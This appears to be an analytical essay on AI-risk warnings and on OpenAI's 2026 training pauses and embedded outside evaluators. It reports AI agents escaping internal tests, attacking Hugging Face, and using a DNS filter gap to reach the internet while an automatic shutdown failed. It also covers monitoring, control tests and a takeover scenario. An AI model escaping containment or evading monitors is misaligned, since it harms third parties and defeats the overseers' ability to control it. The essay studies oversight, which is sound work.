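One person can publish a warning with little effort, and if everyone ignores it, the world seems no worse off. That makes public warnings an obvious candidate for the "worth a try" argument. In March 2023 thousands of people asked AI companies to pause, and none did. In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher resigned from Anthropic. Within three weeks the heads of three AI companies had backed some way of pacing AI development, the President had called fears about AI a hoax, and dozens of accounts were attacking AI safety groups online.

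### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts could audit. The letter called for governments to impose the pause if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter came out.

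No leading company paused. Google was training Gemini by May. OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but Altman didn't attribute this to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. Rethink Priorities estimated that spring that 51% of American adults supported a pause and 25% opposed one, so public opinion wasn't the obstacle. But few supporters had a reason to campaign for a pause. Fortune (2026) notes that ChatGPT was then five months old, data centres were not yet a political issue, and there was no public anger that could have strengthened a warning.

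The pause could have done harm if the companies had agreed to it. The limit applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI would have stopped training stronger systems while its rivals caught up. In the race model, a smaller lead means less caution. The new safety rules would have had to make up for that loss of caution.

Amodei objects for a different reason, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models offer almost endless material for studying alignment.

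Suppose researchers learned a tenth as much from a month of alignment research in 2023 as they do now. A six-month pause would then have been worth about 18 days of today's research. Christiano's preference for losing time early rather than late rests on the same idea. Amodei is probably right about the research, but the signatories also wanted time for other work, which his objection doesn't cover. Legislators and security teams can prepare without a dangerous model to study, and California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. A pause would have delayed this summer's models by less than six months, because chips would have kept improving, but it would still have given governments more time to prepare.

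### September 2026

By 2026 the audience for these warnings had changed. In April, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) described a public backlash that had been growing for some time. Over the summer, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed pacing development.

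On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, not fake. Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

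The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

By 10 September Coxon's thread had reached more than 100 million accounts, and employees of OpenAI were voicing similar fears. Fortune saw the response of two senators, the left-wing Bernie Sanders and the conservative Ted Cruz, as a sign that politicians could now discuss human extinction without risking their careers. The thread had 173 million views by 25 September, though a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

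On 12 September Amodei published his essay. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face's. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, but didn't propose to stop training them. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

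By 14 September President Trump had rejected a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters.

Coxon was not responsible for all of this. Amodei writes that he had changed his mind over several months, and he probably didn't draft the essay and settle Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators in four days. The resignation is more likely to have affected when he published and how many people paid attention. Hubinger's statement was a direct response to Coxon, and it may have been the more informative of the two, since he still runs the work he was describing. The summer's incidents would have worried people anyway, but OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack had drawn far less attention.

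### What the polls measured

Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI gained more prominence with the public in a week than in the previous year. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in late September, "little changed" since March. Other concerns about AI were growing fast, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which is based on a poll of 18–21 September.

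People didn't necessarily adopt Coxon's particular fear. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% worried more about the agents.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. The table shows the share of people who chose each answer.

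| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Slow down or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77% | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% | 22 |
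| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% | 23 |

Support for slowing or stopping AI development depends a great deal on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac's interviewers added "until their safety can be evaluated" and found 22 points more support than CBS had found a week earlier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) says in its headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". In that poll, 43% chose slowing down and only 12% chose stopping.

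The gap between the parties was 10 points in January and more than 20 in every autumn poll that reported results by party. The increase is probably too large to be sampling error, although the pollsters asked different questions. On the three questions about whether AI is moving too fast, Republicans were at least as worried in the autumn as in January, so the gap grew because Democrats became more worried. The parties differ especially on strong fears. YouGov reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

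A widening gap between the parties can matter even if nobody becomes less worried. A federal law usually needs support from both parties, so more concern among Democrats helps little if Republican leaders come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. That hasn't fully happened. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Neither is clearly the party people trust on AI, since 39% of adults trust neither to handle it well. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% in the same poll disapproved of how Trump was dealing with AI.

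A month after the resignation, concern was still high, but other subjects mattered more to voters. In an AP-NORC survey of 8–12 October, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In Gallup's October poll, 30% of voters called the building of data centres extremely important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading priorities. These figures don't show how far AI had risen or fallen in importance since September. To learn whether the warnings had a lasting effect, pollsters would need to repeat the September questions after the elections, when there is less campaigning and the thread is no longer news.

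### The backlash

Attacks on AI safety groups had begun before Coxon resigned. In June, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused effective altruists of building Humans First, a conservative group critical of AI, as a fake grassroots movement. The charge had some basis. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two leaders of the Center for AI Safety were involved in talks about creating the group. By April, safety groups were also recruiting popular video creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The non-profit ControlAI had worked with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

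The attacks multiplied after 8 September. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to the "censorship industry" that the foundation believes grew up around social media. The paper singled out METR, the evaluator Anthropic favours, partly because its chief executive had supported open borders.

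Tyler Johnston, writing for the newsletter *Model Republic*, tried to find out who was behind the campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as the super PAC network Leading the Future.

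The study is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest promoted the backlash heavily, but weaker evidence that they coordinated it, because a sudden spike would also be expected if many people reacted separately to the same famous thread. Johnston searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them, so he can't estimate from his sample what share of all criticism came from the industry. He found several prominent critics with no known ties to it, including some on the left. He also has a stake in the dispute, because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too.

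*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that Coxon's resignation was part of a well-orchestrated media strategy. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, points out that Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021. The next year, a foundation that finances much of effective altruism reportedly gave Coxon a scholarship of about $20,000. Coxon has said that he hopes to work on communicating AI risks to the public.

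This evidence suggests that Coxon was worried about AI before he ever trained a large model. His resignation is therefore weaker evidence about what the companies know, since his alarm may not have come from anything he saw inside. But it doesn't show that anybody else planned the thread. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, and calls the exact size of the scholarship "online gossip". Coxon also left two months before he would have received his shares, which may have cost him millions of dollars. This strongly suggests that he meant what he wrote, but doesn't show that he was right.

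### The critics' own case

Some critics made a policy argument that doesn't depend on Coxon's motives. Writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less safe. He expects that if governments ban uncontrolled research, a few companies will own the technology, the public won't know what it can do, and nobody else will have the tools to defend against its misuse. His example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by people in the safety community. In the happier one, the US government puts all the AI laboratories under presidential control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government.

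Petti identifies a real danger, the concentration of power that also worries Helen Toner. Amodei's plan has this problem too. He admits that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging", probably in part because competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. But Petti's argument is much stronger against some proposals than others. SB 53, for example, reduces secrecy in AI by forcing companies to publish their safety plans. Warnings that lead to more laws like it spread knowledge, but the people who issue them can't choose whether a frightened government will prefer such laws or a government-run project, which would concentrate knowledge.

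Others who want tough regulation also distrusted the warnings. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. By October some on the left were suspicious too, for example in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (2026).

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) disputes the claim that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or shut out competitors. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also notes that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander isn't neutral either, since he helped write *AI 2027*, but his evidence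 makes it very unlikely that the companies made up the fear. It doesn't rebut Karpf, because a person can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the solution that suits his own company.

### Does alarm win people over?

The polls can't separate the effect of Coxon's warning from the effects of everything else that happened in September. Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning, although most of them are about health or climate change.

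Frightening messages usually work to some extent. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, mostly from studies of health messages. The frightening messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who saw one ended up further in the intended direction than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone has no next step as obvious as quitting is for a smoker.

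In a 2024 experiment with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of promoting action on climate change. A message full of bad news increased information sharing the most, by about 12%, but it reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees. If AI warnings work the same way, they will spread very well online but produce much less action than their view counts suggest.

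Dire messages can also make some people dismiss the problem. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article about global warming with either a hopeful or a catastrophic ending. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the catastrophic version. The sample was small, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, so this is a possible risk rather than the normal result.

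In the most relevant test, three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. That counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems, though such experiments last only a few minutes.

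Disruptive protest is riskier for the people who do it. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had participants read about movements that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking roads and damaging property. Extreme tactics lowered support for the movement in all six experiments, and for its central cause in five. But extreme tactics may help more moderate groups. Two experiments with 2,772 people, published by Brent Simpson and colleagues in 2022, found that a radical group's tactics, but not its demands, increased support for a moderate group in the same movement.

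Researchers found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in November 2022. They surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption, and support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group, so other news could explain such a small rise.

The findings on extreme tactics don't apply to Coxon, who gave up money and disrupted nobody, but they do apply to anyone who responds to such warnings with violence. A violent attack on an AI company could reduce support for slowing AI down, and it would give critics much stronger grounds for criticism than an old scholarship does.

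### What a warner can take back

The people who issue a warning can correct it, withdraw a signature or change what they are asking for, but a correction rarely reaches as many people as the original. Coxon's thread got about 170 million views. If a retraction got a tenth as many, more than 150 million views of the warning would have no matching correction. He also can't regain the influence he had inside Anthropic.

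A person who gives a public warning can't reverse some of its other effects. Once voters associate a subject with one party, politicians in the other party gain by opposing it. The 2023 letter may have contributed to this early on. Marc Andreessen published his manifesto against the idea of "existential risk" seven months later. Silence can be irreversible too, since a warning is no use after the catastrophe. Coxon also had good reason to think that some others who knew the facts agreed with him, because more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already endorsed pacing. That makes the unilateralist's curse less of a concern.

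Lost credibility is the harm that warners can do most to prevent. Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose he had said exactly 10%, and a listener gives even odds to his being right and to there being no danger at all. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the listener should still think there is a 47% chance that he was right, because his forecast gave that outcome a 90% chance. But if the listener remembers only that an expert predicted the end of the world, and takes that to mean a 90% chance, the figure falls to 9% after the same ten years. The damage comes from the difference between what the expert said and what people heard, and other experts who never made the prediction lose credibility too.

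Amodei's warning can be checked much sooner. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a worry, not a forecast, and a system could have the ability without ever using it. If nothing like this has happened by September 2027, his critics are unlikely to mention either point. He could publish now how likely he thinks this scenario is and what evidence would show that his worry was mistaken, while people still remember what he wrote.

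## Temporary pauses and outside evaluators inside AI companies

A company can quickly end a training pause or withdraw outside researchers' access, but nobody can take back a public warning. OpenAI paused part of its training twice in 2026. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, the first step in Amodei's plan for slowing AI down. The most obvious risks of these measures are small, such as a few lost weeks or an unread report. But they can also create false confidence, as when OpenAI came out of its first pause believing that its systems were more secure than they were.

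### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the summer's attack on Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives a second reason, which is that the company had decided on 7 August that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might be capable of cyberattacks at the level its safety policy calls "Critical".

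Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then restarted the jobs one by one as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

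OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, cut more jobs off from the internet and monitored far more of its training. Detectors now check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the job.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no sum. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the jobs it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers won't pay for this. The monitoring may cost more than the pauses. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. The monitoring uses a sixth of the total computing on every job it covers, for as long as OpenAI keeps it.

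On 20 September another agent got out while training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and reached a public chatbot that way, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the flag counted as a top-priority alert, staff should have dismissed it or stopped the job within 30 minutes, so they were two hours late.

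OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and trying again to break its own defences. Work restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then, the company had blocked internet access for its most advanced training.

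In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that the company can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A halt that fast would have prevented most of the two and a half hours in September. But the 35 seconds start with the order, so the agent could still have been online for up to 15 minutes before the first alert.

### Evaluators inside the office

In the past, outside evaluators tested most models through an external interface shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that this misses risks that depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, as the Hugging Face attack showed. It recommends *embedded assessments*, in which evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices.

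METR had already tried this on a small scale. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

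Anthropic went much further on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

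OpenAI's agreements are narrower. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

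Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four outside evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it discusses anything substantive with staff outside an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) is glad that OpenAI made this arrangement voluntarily but thinks it breaks Altman's promise. It seems he is right about the promise, unless the later phases go much further.

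### False reassurance

OpenAI's first pause produced false reassurance within five weeks. The company argued that its September training run was safe on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The known damage was small this time.

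Nobody has yet shown that an outside evaluator's report led a company to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided, but it could happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and an evaluator with narrow access would find it one time in ten. If the evaluator finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is still 18%. Executives who believe the evaluator would have found a flaw nine times in ten will put the chance at 2%.

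The harm from a clean report depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company was going to release the model anyway, the evaluator can only help, by occasionally finding a flaw. A clean report is dangerous mainly when the company was holding the model back, as Anthropic is doing now.

METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The results were not falsely reassuring, since an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could easily have left out the point about the threshold.

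METR's reasoning is harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing methods for faster AI research would be a capability externality. In the spring, the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* redacted almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, because the spring report was about AI agents misbehaving and the autumn one was about how Anthropic speeds up its research.

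### Dependence, leaks and political attacks

According to its website, METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies or donations from their employees, but it does use significant free access to their models. In the six months to August it raised commitments of about $71 million, so no AI company can ruin it by withdrawing money, but a company can refuse to let it in. The fear is that evaluators will soften their findings to be invited back, though so far there is no public evidence of this.

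A company could also get lenient reports from honest evaluators by choosing among them, because of the optimizer's curse. If it always picks the most favourable of four equally skilled evaluators with independent errors, that evaluator's judgment is about one standard deviation too favourable on average. OpenAI invited four organisations at once, which reduces this worry, though it approves the individual Transluce staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access.

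Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has the least independent role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

Evaluators could also leak secrets, and this harm would be the hardest to undo. If a thief obtained training methods through an evaluator, a careless developer could use them to catch up, and nobody could take the methods back. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its computer systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. METR's staff at Anthropic work on Anthropic's laptops, which reduces the risk of a leak.

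The political attacks on METR after Coxon's resignation have not yet visibly affected its access, since both companies later announced work with it. But politicians could dismiss an alarming report as partisan, or companies could start to prefer evaluators who have no political enemies. METR's best defence is to publish its evidence, so even justified redactions make it more vulnerable to these attacks.

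### Ground lost to rivals

Rivals did carry on while OpenAI paused. In August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web. Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 5.5, and METR's evaluation of the model is dated 22 September, two days after the second escape.

The pauses did not necessarily change which company was ahead. Anthropic was probably ahead already, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. If two companies are six months apart, a complete stop of 25 days changes the gap by about 14%. The worse outcome, in which a less careful company takes the lead because a careful one paused, is still hypothetical. It becomes more likely as AI speeds up research, because if the pace doubles, rivals can make as much progress during a 25-day pause as they previously made in 50 days.

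The downside of a short pause by one company is close to capped, as long as the company doesn't resume with too much confidence. The downside of letting in outside evaluators is less limited, because a leak or a misread report could do far more harm than the arrangement costs. I still think both were worth trying in 2026, because the companies were going to train these models anyway and the evaluators have already found weaknesses that the companies had missed.

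### What makes a trial informative

A small, reversible measure has option value if people learn from it whether to go further. They will learn little unless it has a question that the results could answer either way, a date for reviewing the answer, published results, and someone able to end it. A company that sets no question can call any outcome a success, and a measure with no review date may continue out of habit, as the prison visits did.

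Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing the developer's specific safety claims, since each could prove false. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They also want the company to say publicly which recommendations it will adopt.

The table shows how the arrangements of 2026 compare on the first three features.

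| Arrangement | Question | Date for review | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | None made public beforehand | None made public | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI's second pause | Is the gap closed, and can testers still break the defences? | None, but conditions for resuming | OpenAI's own account |
| METR at Anthropic | Broad; the first study asked how much AI speeds up research there | Ongoing | Yes, with redactions |
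| Apollo at OpenAI | Do models try to undermine human control, and would anyone notice? | After four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | How did models misbehave in the largest reinforcement learning run? | After a first phase | Yes, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well do OpenAI's tests catch deception and cheating? | After six weeks, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 | Yes, but nothing on internal-only models |
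| Goodfire at OpenAI | No single question; it helps to monitor and debug training | No fixed date | Findings as the work goes on |

Apollo's evaluation is the best designed. Apollo will test four claims, including that training didn't reward models for undermining control and that models haven't tried to undermine it inside the company. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce's terms have a more serious gap, because the public won't see its results for any model that only OpenAI uses, and both escapes happened during OpenAI's internal work. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

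On the fourth feature, the company can end any of these arrangements, which makes them reversible but also lets the company end them because it dislikes the findings. No evaluator can stop the training it is studying. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, but a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its opinion. Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved concerns to go to the company's board and eventually to a government body. Illinois already requires a yearly outside audit.

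A company can give evaluators' findings more weight without waiting for a law. OpenAI said in September what would allow it to resume training. Before Apollo and Transluce report their findings, it could also say which ones would make it pause again.
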